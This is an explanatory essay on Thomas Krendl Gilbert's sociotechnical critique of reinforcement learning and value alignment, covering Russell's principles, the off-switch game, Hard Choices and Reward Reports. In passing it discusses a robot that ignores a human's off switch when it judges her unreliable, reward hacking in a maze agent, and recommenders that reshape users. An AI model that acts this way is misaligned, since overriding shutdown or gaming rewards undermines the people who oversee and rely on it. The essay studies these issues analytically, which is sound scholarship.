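# Thomas Krendl Gilbert's sociotechnical critique of reinforcement learning and AI alignment

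## Gilbert's training at Berkeley and the alignment theory he criticized

Thomas Krendl Gilbert is a social theorist of artificial intelligence (AI) who writes mostly with engineers, lawyers and public policy scholars. He and his co-authors argue that choosing what an AI system optimizes is a political decision. They think that learning people's preferences cannot settle this decision, and that the people the system affects should remain able to object to it.

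Gilbert earned a BA at Northwestern University, went to Denmark as a Fulbright Scholar, and then designed his own doctorate in Machine Ethics and Epistemology at the University of California, Berkeley, according to New America's profile *Thomas Krendl Gilbert*. In his dissertation, *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, he asked how people could use AI tools to reorganize their choices about living together, which he distinguished from the more usual question of how to predict or protect the way people already decide. His interests in those years ranged from democratic theory to automated vehicles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Thomas Krendl Gilbert*.

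The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), the Berkeley institute founded by computer scientist Stuart Russell, provided some support for Gilbert's early research. He was there as a doctoral student, according to CHAI's own notices, although some accounts call him a former CHAI postdoc. CHAI called him a "machine ethics researcher" in its 2020 notice on *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, and a PhD candidate and research fellow in its 2021 notice *Tom Gilbert Publishes Simons Institute White Paper*. In May 2021, CHAI announced that he had graduated and would start a postdoc that fall at Cornell Tech's Digital Life Initiative in New York (CHAI, 2021).

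While still at Berkeley, he became the first Law and Society Fellow at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. He later advised the New York Academy of Sciences on its AI & Society initiative. He recalled in the Academy's *Staff Spotlight* that in his second week there he testified to the New York City Council about AI in public schools. He also founded and runs Hortus AI, which aims to help local communities adopt AI on their own terms.

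### Reinforcement learning

Much of Gilbert's work concerns reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that maximize total reward over time. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) explains RL with an imaginary video app. A video starts when the user opens the app, and another follows whether she swipes to skip it or watches to the end.

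Each time, the system picks a video, which is its action. It bases the pick on observations, here the record of what the user has watched and skipped. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. An engineer could write one by hand, such as "show recent videos on the topic this user most often finishes". But that policy would soon bore the user, and it would never show new topics the user might like.

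In RL, the engineer supplies a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behavior, and the system learns its own rule, or policy, for choosing videos. The obvious reward is minutes watched. The system recommends videos, measures how long the user stays, and adjusts its policy toward the recommendations that earned more reward, while occasionally trying unfamiliar topics.

The score covers a whole sequence of choices. Let t number the steps, with t = 0 for the present choice, and let rₜ be the reward at step t. The usual aim is a policy that makes the following sum as large as possible on average:

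Σₜ γᵗ rₜ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The sign Σₜ means "add up over all steps t", and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a sensational clip would hold a viewer for ten minutes, after which she closes the app for good, while a quieter series would hold her for four minutes at every step from now on. The clip is worth 10. The series is worth 4/(1 − γ), which is 8 if γ is 0.5 and 40 if γ is 0.9, so the best policy is to show the clip when γ is 0.5 and the series when γ is 0.9.

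So before any learning starts, the engineer has made at least two decisions about the viewer: that minutes are what matters, and how much next month's minutes matter compared with tonight's. Such decisions make up the specification, which is the designer's choice of what the system can observe and do, how far ahead it plans and what it is rewarded for. Gilbert and colleagues point out that people presumably do not visit a platform to spend as long as possible on it. They add that choosing a reward often amounts to making public policy.

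### Russell's answer: machines that learn what people want

Russell also thinks that designers cannot safely write down a fixed objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he uses the term "standard model" for defining an objective and leaving the machine to pursue it, with RL as one instance. He argues that people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a wrong objective would defend itself against anyone who tried to interfere. In his everyday example, which is close to the video app, an algorithm that maximizes clicks can do better by changing its users so that their clicks become easier to predict.

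His remedy belongs to value alignment, the project of building AI systems that learn and pursue what people value. It rests on three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell's slides from January 2017, posted by the Future of Life Institute (2017), have "values" where the later version has "preferences". Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) note that "values" may refer to what people happen to prefer or to ethical principles that someone could reasonably defend, and that we learn about these in different ways. Watching behavior can plausibly show what people prefer, but it is much less clear that it can show which principles are defensible.

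The technique behind the third principle is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary RL starts with a reward function and produces behavior. Inverse RL starts with behavior and infers the reward function that would make sense of it. In one common version the machine gives each candidate reward function R a starting probability P(R), then watches a person do b and revises:

P(R | b) ∝ P(b | R) × P(R)

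Here P(b | R) is the probability that someone with reward function R would do b, P(R | b) is the probability of R after observing b, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If a viewer skips nine loud clips and finishes a long lecture, reward functions that favor lectures become more probable.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a related case in which a machine learns a cook's taste for butter in risotto from her choices between pairs of recipes. After thirty comparisons, the machine's estimate ranked the recipes as she did but did not match her exact scale of satisfaction. More comparisons would not have fixed this, because many scales produce the same ranking.

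Russell and his colleagues go further with "assistance games," in which a person and a machine act together. Only the person knows what she wants, and the machine's sole task is to achieve it. Because she knows the machine is learning from her, she may choose actions that teach it.

The best argument for this design is that it gives a machine a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) imagine a robot considering an action without knowing its value to a human, U. The robot can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or press the off switch.

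Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because a rational human lets the good action through and stops the bad one. The robot therefore does better by its own estimate if it leaves the switch alone. In general, waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, which is never less than the better of the other two options. The advantage is strictly positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes, and it shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain.

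This is a substantial result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that earlier attempts to adjust a machine's goals so that it would tolerate being switched off had at best made it indifferent. In their own game, the robot has an incentive to keep the switch working because its goal is to help.

The result depends on the human usually judging well. If she decides correctly with probability q, waiting in the example is worth 10q − 4, and the robot should ignore her once q falls below 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this implication and say that an automated car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. Benavoli and colleagues later obtained the same kind of result using machine learning models and a human who chooses almost at random between options she can barely tell apart. In their version too, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it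 is uncertain.

The game also has only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that she could represent the whole human race, but they assume that she acts, at least roughly, on a single utility function, and they leave adding a second human to future work. Russell himself lists as open problems how a machine should decide when its actions affect several people and how it should handle preferences that change over time. A viewer, her children and the makers of the videos may want different things from the app, and even a machine that knew all their preferences exactly would need a rule for weighing them.

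Gilbert's disagreement with CHAI's theory is mostly about where a reward function comes from. The 2022 white paper discusses inverse reward design, a related method for inferring what designers meant when they wrote a reward function. Gilbert and his colleagues grant that the method addresses some specification errors. They object that it does not treat design choices as something people might contest, and that it takes for granted the norms a designer needs to pick a suitable reward.

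### Two early papers on bias

Gilbert had begun working on these questions a few years earlier, in the debate over bias in machine learning. Fairness researchers mostly looked for bias in training data. If lenders used to turn down women, a model trained on their decisions will tend to do the same, and the natural remedy is to correct the data or the model's output.

In *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018) considered this too narrow. Gilbert, then in Berkeley's rhetoric department, wrote the paper with two electrical engineers and a researcher from the School of Information. They adopted a distinction from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who had argued in 1996 that computer systems can also acquire bias from technical decisions and from use.

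Predictive policing, where a department uses past records to decide where to send patrols, illustrates both. The model's builders want to predict crime, but they have no record of all crimes, so they train it on arrests. Using arrests to stand in for crime is a judgment that someone has to justify. Dobbe and colleagues find similar judgments in how designers measure things, which features and model type they choose, and which errors they try hardest to avoid. They call technical bias a problem of epistemology, meaning it concerns what designers count as knowledge and on what grounds.

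Suppose that when the system goes into use, two districts have the same crime rate, but last year's records happen to show slightly more arrests in one of them. The department sends more patrols there, the patrols make more arrests, and the new arrests count as confirmation of the model's prediction. Surveillance of that district can keep growing regardless of the true crime rate. Accurate initial records would not rule this out, because the system helps produce the records it later learns from.

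This paper connects Gilbert's work on bias to RL. Dobbe and colleagues remark that machine learning systems in a feedback loop with society may be better described as RL systems, even if their builders thought they were only making predictions. The position paper reports no measurements of its own; for the runaway loop, they rely on a study by Danielle Ensign and colleagues. They also admit that social systems are harder to model than aircraft or power grids. Their proposals are modest: keeping an open record of biases, reflecting on how one's own background shapes the problem, and finding out from users and other affected people which values are at stake. They ask "who gets to decide?" about the trade-off between kinds of error, but do not answer the question.

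A year later Gilbert and the engineer Yonatan Mintz turned to the designers' own reactions in *Epistemic Therapy for Bias in Automated Decision Making* (2019), which borrows the term "alief" from the philosopher Tamar Gendler. An alief is a habitual response that combines an association, a feeling and an impulse to act, and it can contradict what a person believes. For example, someone on a glass skywalk may shrink back despite believing that it is safe.

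Gilbert and Mintz describe the reverse case. They treat an AI system's explicit statements as a kind of machine-made belief, and they call a statement an "alief-discordant belief" when it offends the moral habits of the people who built the system. On their account, bias is the engineers' name for a clash between the system's output and their own intuitions, and engineers may correct the data without examining that clash.

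Gilbert and Mintz give the example of software that captions a photograph of a woman snowboarding as a man snowboarding. Other researchers had trained a captioning model to avoid this error by sorting gendered words into male and female classes and rewarding the model for staying undecided between them when the image gave too little evidence. Gilbert and Mintz object that this repair builds a gender binary into the model, and that the engineers fixed an output that felt wrong without asking what they themselves assumed about gender.

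The criticism is a little hard on the fix, which does stop the software from guessing a person's sex from a snowboard. Gilbert and Mintz also give no test for deciding whether to trust the intuition or the machine's statement when they conflict. Discussing a controversial study in which researchers claimed to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces, they warn against both dismissing an unwelcome correlation and accepting it too quickly. They advise investigating it. Their evidence throughout is their reading of published cases.

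Gilbert and Mintz spread responsibility across the whole process. Those who collect data should document why they did so, and people classified using the data should be able to challenge it. Outside specialists should be able to question a model's assumptions. Engineers deal with whatever remains unresolved, and Gilbert and Mintz want them trained to notice their own discomfort and trace its source. This gives the engineering profession the final say, whereas "Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence", which the two wrote with Dobbe, gives other stakeholders' dissent a place in development itself.

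## Hard Choices: why safety cannot be read off people's preferences, 2019–2021

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face-matching service, by searching publicly available arrest photographs for members of Congress. Rekognition falsely matched 28 members to people in the photographs, and 40 percent of those members were people of color. The ACLU concluded that the service was unsafe for uses such as police work. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold, the score at which the software reports a match, lower than the company recommended for a high-risk task.

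Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz analyzed this dispute in the 2019 version of "Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence". They thought the two sides disagreed about what "safe" means, which more testing would not settle. To Amazon, a service was safe if it worked as the company and its customers had agreed, while the ACLU required it to protect vulnerable people from harm, whatever the contracts said. In 2021 the three authors published a longer version that extended the point into a general argument about what an AI system can learn from the people it affects.

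### What there may be nothing to learn about

In the later version, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz distinguish normative uncertainty, where a standard exists but the system has yet to learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where nobody has agreed on a standard. If a city has a settled rule about how many false matches it will tolerate, software could in principle learn that rule from examples, but no amount of data about residents' behavior will contain a rule they have never agreed on. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz think that value alignment treats indeterminacy as if it were uncertainty. Their later argument depends on this distinction, which they had not drawn in 2019, when they used "normative uncertainty" for both.

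Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz trace indeterminacy to vagueness, which philosophers often explain with a heap of sand. If you remove one grain at a time, eventually no heap remains, yet no single grain seems to make the difference. In the same way, no single false match turns a safe system into an unsafe one. They describe three philosophical responses to this puzzle and pair each with a part of AI research.

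An epistemicist thinks that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap, and that we don't know it but more information would help. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz classify value alignment as epistemicist, including Russell's three principles, because it assumes that one option is always better than, worse than or equal to another, and that enough observation will show which. Epistemicists favor preference learning as feedback. Gilbert and his coauthors object that some behavior is too sparse to learn from, and that people may have good reasons for not wanting a machine to watch them.

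An ontic incomparabilist holds that even complete knowledge of the universe would not determine where the heap ends. Applied to values, this means that no scheme can rank everything people care about, and that every formal scheme leaves somebody out. Some critics of facial recognition reason this way. Luke Stark has compared the technology to plutonium and would regulate it so heavily that hardly anyone could use it. The kind of feedback that fits this view is refusal. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz take refusal seriously but doubt that it can produce a fairer society without other kinds of feedback.

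A semantic indeterminist thinks that "heap" means whatever a community of speakers agrees it means, so Romans and Persians could set different thresholds for a heap without either being wrong. "Hard Choices" associates this view with research on fairness in machine learning, which has produced many competing definitions of fairness. Companies use these definitions to check for equitable outcomes across groups, but someone still has to choose which definition to use. "Hard Choices" notes that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for regulating AI left precise technical solutions partly to the provider's discretion.

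The sorting is rather loose. Both versions quote Mark Zuckerberg's bet that a "fundamental mathematical law" governs whom and what people care about, but the 2019 version uses it as an example of semantic indeterminism and the 2021 version as an example of epistemicism, which it fits much better.

"Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence" takes its position from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose someone is choosing between training as a nurse and training as a carpenter, and finds neither better. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher wage for carpenters would settle the matter, but often it does not. Chang calls such options "on a par." They are "in the same neighborhood of value" and so can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equal. Choosing between them is a hard choice, which calculation cannot settle, so the chooser has to create a reason by committing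 to one option.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz acknowledge that Chang was writing about a single person, and they extend her idea to stakeholders, meaning everyone involved in an AI system or affected by it. Two designs may look interchangeable to an engineer but serve values that have no common scale. To build either one, the engineer still has to put those values on a common scale. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz consider this choice political because stakeholders with different interests and unequal power will disagree about how to make it.

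They therefore want developers to set up channels for dissent. They take from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson the idea that dissent keeps decisions experimental and open to revision, as well as restraining the majority. Such an objection differs from the data a preference learner is built to use, because it challenges the grounds on which people had agreed to the design. In 2019 they concluded that AI safety should aim at deliberation, and denied that deliberation was a means to safety at all. In 2021 they called it "not just the procedure", which makes it both goal and means. The change was sensible, since much of their advice is about procedure.

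### Joining AI safety and AI ethics

Sorting the field in this way also supported the case for bringing two research communities together. One worried about existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could do irreparable harm to civilization, and the other about discrimination and inequality. In 2019 Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz placed both concerns on one continuum of social harm and argued that both communities were reaching the limits of formal definitions. On the safety side, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) had described errors in reward functions as largely unavoidable. On the fairness side, Alexandra Chouldechova had shown that formal definitions of fairness involve trade-offs. If preference learning, refusal and equitable outcomes each deal with part of the problem, each community needs the kinds of feedback that others have developed.

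*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) made the comparison more systematic. Gilbert's co-authors were Sarah Dean and Nathan Lambert, engineers at Berkeley, and Tom Zick, at Harvard. The four added a third field, which they called human-in-the-loop autonomy, covering robotics and control engineering for machines that operate around people. They asked four questions about each field.

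| Question | AI safety | Fair machine learning | Human-in-the-loop autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value: what does the field count as good work? | Modeling all human preferences, with probabilities for what is unknown | Turning institutions' existing criteria into guarantees about who gets what | Precise control of a system among people |
| Optimization: how does the system relate to the world around it? | Designers set incentives that lead to a chosen result | The system classifies people and treats the world as given | Designers start from physical laws and customs and calculate which states the system can reach |
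| Consensus: who agrees on the risks, and how? | Technical experts, through forecasts | Several disciplines and affected people, through debate | Companies and regulators, through certification |
| Failure: what happens when the design is wrong? | Designers try to prove benefit in advance and keep an off switch | People contest the system or refuse it | Backup systems keep it stable |

Dean and colleagues use consumer drones to show how the fields differ. A control engineer tries to guarantee that a drone will not hit anyone. An AI safety researcher worries about what swarms of drones might do in the long run if they misread human intentions. A fairness researcher asks whom the cameras identify, and may conclude that nobody should use drones for surveillance. These concerns are compatible, and a regulator would probably want to consult all three people. The four questions are less helpful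 when the fields' recommendations conflict, because Dean and colleagues compare the fields without ranking them.

The two larger communities did start to meet. In November 2023 they held a two-day workshop at Stanford, which *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes in detail. The speakers included Lambert and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked on the off-switch game at Berkeley and presented a mathematical argument for inclusion that he had developed with Simon Zhuang.

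The argument starts with a person who cares about several things and a machine that optimizes only some of them. Under mild assumptions, the machine keeps taking resources from whatever its objective omits until the result is arbitrarily bad for her. Hadfield-Menell then extended the argument from one person's several concerns to several people. If a recommender system ignores what one group cares about, that group eventually ends up worse off, rather than just missing out on the benefits. Some in the audience noted that the proof assumes the features are independent, which may not be true in real systems. Even so, Hadfield-Menell, a safety researcher, used safety mathematics to reach a conclusion that Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz had reached through political theory.

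One workshop is modest evidence of a merger. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, told the same audience that the community had become a culture with its own terminology, source texts and claims to knowledge. Seth Lazar, one of the organizers, held a workshop on the same theme in Rio de Janeiro in 2024.

### A city's cameras: an illustration

In 2019 Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz followed Rekognition through three stages: design, training and deployment. In 2021 they replaced these stages with a cycle of four practices, each with its own dilemma. The following example, including its numbers, is invented to show how the practices work. A city plans to connect its street cameras to software that compares passing faces with a police watchlist.

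Sociotechnical specification settles what the system is for and who has a say in it. The dilemma is between inclusion and resolution. If only the police and the vendor attend the meetings, they may quickly agree on requirements that many residents would reject, but if the city also invites residents, shopkeepers, defense lawyers and people with old arrest records, the group may never agree on any. "Hard Choices" advises settling in advance only those questions that would otherwise stop the system from working, and leaving the rest for stakeholders to judge as they arise.

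Featurization is the choice of what the system can represent. The city can leave out too much, which *Hard Choices* calls underfeaturizing. For example, software that doesn't account for lighting might misidentify more people in badly lit districts. The city can also model the wrong things, or misfeaturize. Adding people's gait, companions and past movements might improve accuracy, but a system meant to find a few suspects would then record everyone's daily life. If dissent persists at this stage, *Hard Choices* argues that the city should keep the option of not building the system.

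During optimization, developers tune the software and set the tests it must pass, and they face a dilemma between verification and validation. Suppose the contract allows the software to flag one innocent passer-by in 1,000, and the software meets this standard. If 100,000 people pass the cameras each day and five of them are on the watchlist, the software will still raise about 100 false alarms. Even if it catches all five suspects, roughly 95 percent of its alerts will point at the wrong person. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more suspects. The software can therefore meet its specification (verification) while the city still has to decide whether it is acceptable on the street (validation).

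Engineers usually call the check against the specification verification ("was the system built right?") and the check against real needs validation ("was the right system built?"). Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz swap these two questions in both versions, but their more detailed questions in 2021 mostly follow the usual meanings, so the swap looks like a slip. Either way, the dilemma is how a team with limited time should divide its effort between the two checks.

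Integration puts the system into public life, where people need some combination of exit and voice, terms borrowed from the economist Albert Hirschman. Residents cannot easily avoid the streets the way a dissatisfied customer can leave a shop. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz suggest that vulnerable groups could opt out of a public facial recognition system, but this is difficult because software that skips certain faces may first have to store and recognize them. The city would therefore have to rely mainly on voice, through hearings, complaints that can change the system, and regular public updates. A serious complaint might reopen the question of what the cameras are for.

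### Whether preference learning can cope

A defender of value alignment could answer that nothing stops a machine from learning that two options are on a par. Suppose the city scores two designs from 0 to 10, first on public safety and then on privacy. Design A gets (8, 3) and design B gets (4, 7). An ordinary reward function has to combine the scores into one number:

R = w × safety + (1 − w) × privacy

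Here w is the weight on safety, between 0 and 1. A scores higher if w is above 0.5, and B scores higher if it is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both designs score 5.5, but raising A's safety score from 8 to 8.2 puts A ahead. Such a small improvement should not decide between two options that are on a par, so a single number can represent a tie but not parity.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of reward functions and list alternatives. One is to keep the scores separate, as a vector, and rank one design above another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A and B then remain unranked, even after the small improvement. So the objection applies to systems that compress everything into one reward, but not to preference learning as such. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think a single reward is fine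 for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are happy to trade one value against another.

Chang has proposed that a machine that can represent hard choices should stop and wait for a human when it faces one. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) defines hard choices more broadly and argues that picking arbitrarily is not always wrong. If that is correct, some design choices do not need public deliberation, and Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz would need a way to tell which ones do.

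*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a problem that better representation would not solve. People form their preferences partly through their dealings with AI systems, so a system could satisfy those preferences perfectly because it had changed them. If residents stop objecting to the cameras after five years, they may have weighed the benefits or they may have given up, and a record of their current preferences would look the same in both cases. This supports Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz's demand for channels of dissent that open early and stay open.

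### From one chooser to many

Extending parity from a person to a group is the weakest step in the argument. Suppose the police chief prefers design A and a tenants' leader prefers design B. They are in conflict, but neither faces a hard choice in Chang's sense, because each is sure which design is better. Chang's solution, in which a person commits herself to an option, does not carry over either, because a divided city has no single will to commit.

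The political conclusion can survive without parity, though. A standard way to combine preferences is to add up everyone's utility, with a weight for each person:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here Uᵢ(x) measures how well outcome x satisfies person i, and wᵢ is the weight given to that person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this assumes we can compare satisfaction across people, and that any such comparison needs a moral justification that utility theory cannot supply. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, both affiliated with CHAI, had conceded much the same in 2018. Drawing on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, they wrote that society has to make collective judgments about which values to pursue, so some people's values will inevitably lose out. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz could have based their argument on this older and better-tested result.

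That concession also makes their portrait of alignment research look a little unfair. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract, which can never cover every situation. If someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room and a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract does not mention vases. She knows courts, employers and neighbors would blame her for breaking it. If the boxes held urgent medical supplies, they might blame her for slowing down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can predict such judgments, and they say a community's norms are "not reducible to preferences".

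In the main text of the 2019 version, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz said they were extending this work, but in the appendix they classed it as epistemicist, because the robot would still be learning an order that already exists. Such an order does not always exist. Most communities have a settled view about broken vases, but in 2019 they had none about facial recognition. San Francisco and a handful of other American cities had just banned their own agencies from using it, while elsewhere it was spreading. Even a machine that was excellent at reading norms could not have learned a settled one, because people were still arguing about it.

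### Who ends the deliberation

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz insist that a team must be free not to build a system when dissent persists. Someone has to make that decision, but they do not say who. Choosing not to build also favors one side. Some residents may object to the cameras, while others who have suffered violent crime want them. If the city drops the plan, it sides with the first group. Participants at the Stanford workshop also worried that long discussions could delay justice and that a demand for consensus could favor majority views.

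Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several ways to proceed without actual agreement. Developers could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Where a system barely affects outsiders, each group could run its own. Where it can do serious harm, the parties could at least negotiate minimum safety standards. Running separate systems does not work for street cameras, which film everyone who walks past. Relying on hypothetical agreement gives developers a lot of room to imagine that people have consented, which real dissent is supposed to guard against.

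Contract law offers a more practical model. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose, expecting a court to fill the gap later, when more is known. The court hears both sides and can rule even if they disagree, and the loser can often appeal or campaign to change the law. A city could treat its cameras the same way, by giving a body the authority to decide and setting a fixed date for reopening the decision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield left open whether AI will need specialized legal institutions of this kind.

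## Road traffic, public power and Reward Reports, 2021–2023

A city that plans to revisit a decision about its street cameras on a set date needs a record of what the system has been optimizing, why, and what has changed since it went into use. Between 2021 and 2023, Gilbert and his co-authors worked out what such a record should contain. Their main example was a fleet of self-driving cars that one company runs across a whole city.

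Gilbert's first work in this period was a solo white paper on self-driving cars, "Mapping the Political Economy of Reinforcement Learning Systems", which CHAI announced in February 2021. A chapter of his dissertation, *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, has the same main title. It examines the reward hypothesis, the idea that having a goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. The hypothesis is associated with the RL researcher Richard Sutton.

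Gilbert imagines a self-driving car that cannot recognize debris. It has no accidents and usually arrives on time, but it runs over bits of plastic and glass, damaging itself and perhaps the road. The company could send the car down cleaner streets, improve its vision software or build a tougher chassis. It could also press the city to clear the streets, or to move homeless people away from profitable ones. Any of these might raise the car's reward, but the reward hypothesis doesn't determine which is right, because that depends on who should deal with the debris.

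A defender of the hypothesis could reply that once people have settled this, an engineer can write the answer into the reward. Gilbert largely agrees, because he thinks the hypothesis covers only activities that someone has already specified well. He is interested in who specifies them, and he defines the political economy of RL as the study of where the hypothesis stops applying in a given area of life. COHUBICOL's slides *The Political Economy of Reinforcement Learning* (2021) turn this definition into an open question.

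Gilbert worries that the company will do the specifying by default. An operator could add congestion, pollution and road wear to its reward function and adjust their weights for each city. Boycotts and zoning disputes would then look like slow ways of supplying the same information. He calls this "computational governance" and thinks it would leave out the argument about what makes a good neighborhood.

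### Three kinds of feedback

In their 2022 white paper, Gilbert and colleagues describe three loops between an RL system and the world, and a thermostat can illustrate all three.

In control feedback, a fixed policy reacts to what it observes. A thermostat measures the room's temperature and turns the furnace on or off. In behavioral feedback, the policy itself changes in response to the rewards it earns. A smart thermostat rewarded for a steady temperature might learn to start the furnace sooner. In exo-feedback, the system changes the world in ways that its specification leaves out. Once many homes have smart thermostats, people may expect a different level of comfort, and demand for electricity may shift across a region. No single thermostat measures these changes, but they affect the conditions in which all of them operate.

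Dobbe and colleagues had noted in 2018 that ordinary prediction models can get into such loops too. Engineers who regularly retrain a model do by hand what an RL algorithm does automatically. Many of the dangers therefore come from repeated updating rather than from RL itself.

Designers can sometimes include exo-feedback in the specification. For example, a power company could reward its thermostats for smoothing out regional demand. The system could then earn more reward by influencing how people heat their homes, which may be a worse problem than the original one.

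### Four design choices and their risks

Gilbert and colleagues identify four choices that shape these loops and link each to a main risk.

The discount factor γ determines how far ahead the system plans. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value, so a reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.005 of its value if γ is 0.9, and about 0.6 if γ is 0.99. If a car makes ten decisions a second, 50 steps is five seconds. At 0.9 the car has almost no reason to slow down for a stop sign five seconds ahead, while at 0.99 it has a strong one. Neither value is useful for planning a ten-minute trip, which takes 6,000 steps. For the reward for arriving to keep about half its value, γ has to be roughly 0.9999.

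Gilbert and colleagues expect problems when a car's planning horizon is very short or very long. With a short horizon, the car may slam on its brakes just before the sign, wearing them out and alarming other drivers. With a very long one, it may crawl along to save fuel or prepare for a crowded intersection miles away. A longer horizon also makes more information useful, and some of it may come from sources that people did not expect a car company to use. For example, a fleet that planned a day ahead would do better if it knew its passengers' appointments. Gilbert and colleagues call this risk "inappropriate flow", drawing on Helen Nissenbaum's work on privacy. Longer horizons tend to increase the risk but don't always do so, since a chess program can plan many moves ahead without any personal information.

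**What the system gets rewarded for.** The risk here is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the purpose. Suppose a designer wants an agent to find its way through a maze and uses the reward

r = −‖x − g‖²

where x is the agent's position, g is the goal and ‖x − g‖ is the distance between them. The agent may learn to walk around the outside of the maze, because nothing in the formula mentions going through it.

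Designers can remove parts of a reward one at a time and see how the behavior changes, which may expose the part the system is exploiting. Several reward functions may still pass this test, and someone has to decide what kind of project the system is. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate this choice by comparing designing a dishwasher with teaching a child to wash dishes. Both produce clean plates, but the dishwasher also changes what the sink and the counter are for.

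Designers choose which information a system uses, and leaving some out makes learning easier. Tesla, for example, chose cameras alone for its Autopilot software, while Waymo combined cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Gilbert and colleagues object that Tesla did not document how its decision affected driving behavior such as following distance, so outsiders could not judge the choice.

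They call the associated risk regulatory capture. Economists usually use this term for an agency that has come to serve the industry it oversees. Here it also covers the possibility that a road authority will redesign streets to suit a company's choice of sensors, even without lobbying.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to control it, because others adapt. When many agents learn at once, they can anticipate each other's reactions, but they can also react faster than any regulator. Gilbert and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms responding to one another briefly caused a trillion-dollar market loss, and the 2016 South Australian blackout, when an automatic attempt to draw power from the neighboring state overloaded the connection between the two. These cases show how automated systems can fail together, but they are analogies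 rather than evidence about RL.

### A fleet at a four-way stop

At a four-way stop, drivers, cyclists and pedestrians decide who goes first partly by looking at each other, waving and honking. Gilbert and colleagues consider a fleet whose cars respond only to their distance from other vehicles.

Suppose a cyclist reaches a junction first and looks at the driver opposite to claim her turn. A human driver would probably understand, but the fleet's car detects only that the space ahead is clear, and it goes. Nobody is hurt, so the reward function applies no penalty. After a few weeks the cyclist takes another route, and the fleet's data show fewer conflicts at the junction. The policy has improved by its own measures, even though it caused her to avoid the junction.

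The city may complete this process by adding barriers or telling people to wait. Gilbert and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had suggested that companies work with government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate" instead of building AI to handle someone on a pogo stick. Jaywalking is a precedent. Drawing on the historian Peter Norton, Gilbert writes that by the 1930s American pedestrians had largely given up control of the streets to cars and learned to see themselves as obstacles.

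He and his co-authors describe the company's power as both monopoly and monopsony. A monopoly is a market with one seller. A company that provides most of a city's transport can decide by itself how to weigh travel time against fuel, or how much wear to cause on particular highways. A monopsony is a market with one buyer. Regulators, manufacturers and city departments would all end up supporting the company's chosen sensors, as if it were their only customer.

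The comparison to monopsony is strained, because an ordinary monopsonist pays for what it buys, whereas here taxpayers would cover much of the cost. It would be simpler to say that the company shifts its costs onto the public. In his dissertation, Gilbert traced monopoly to how designers shape rewards and monopsony to how they restrict information, but the 2022 white paper traces both to restricted information. That explanation fits monopoly less well, since a company that defines good driving does so mainly through the reward.

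The white paper matches each kind of feedback with a branch of American law.

| Feedback | Branch of law | What a court or agency might ask about the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Antitrust | Does the company control access to the roads, and should it have to serve everyone on fair terms, as a common carrier does? |
| Behavioral | Liability | Could the designers have foreseen that the cars would learn this harmful behavior? |
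| Exo-feedback | Administrative law | Has the company taken over a public function, and must it then give reasons and respect rights as an agency would? |

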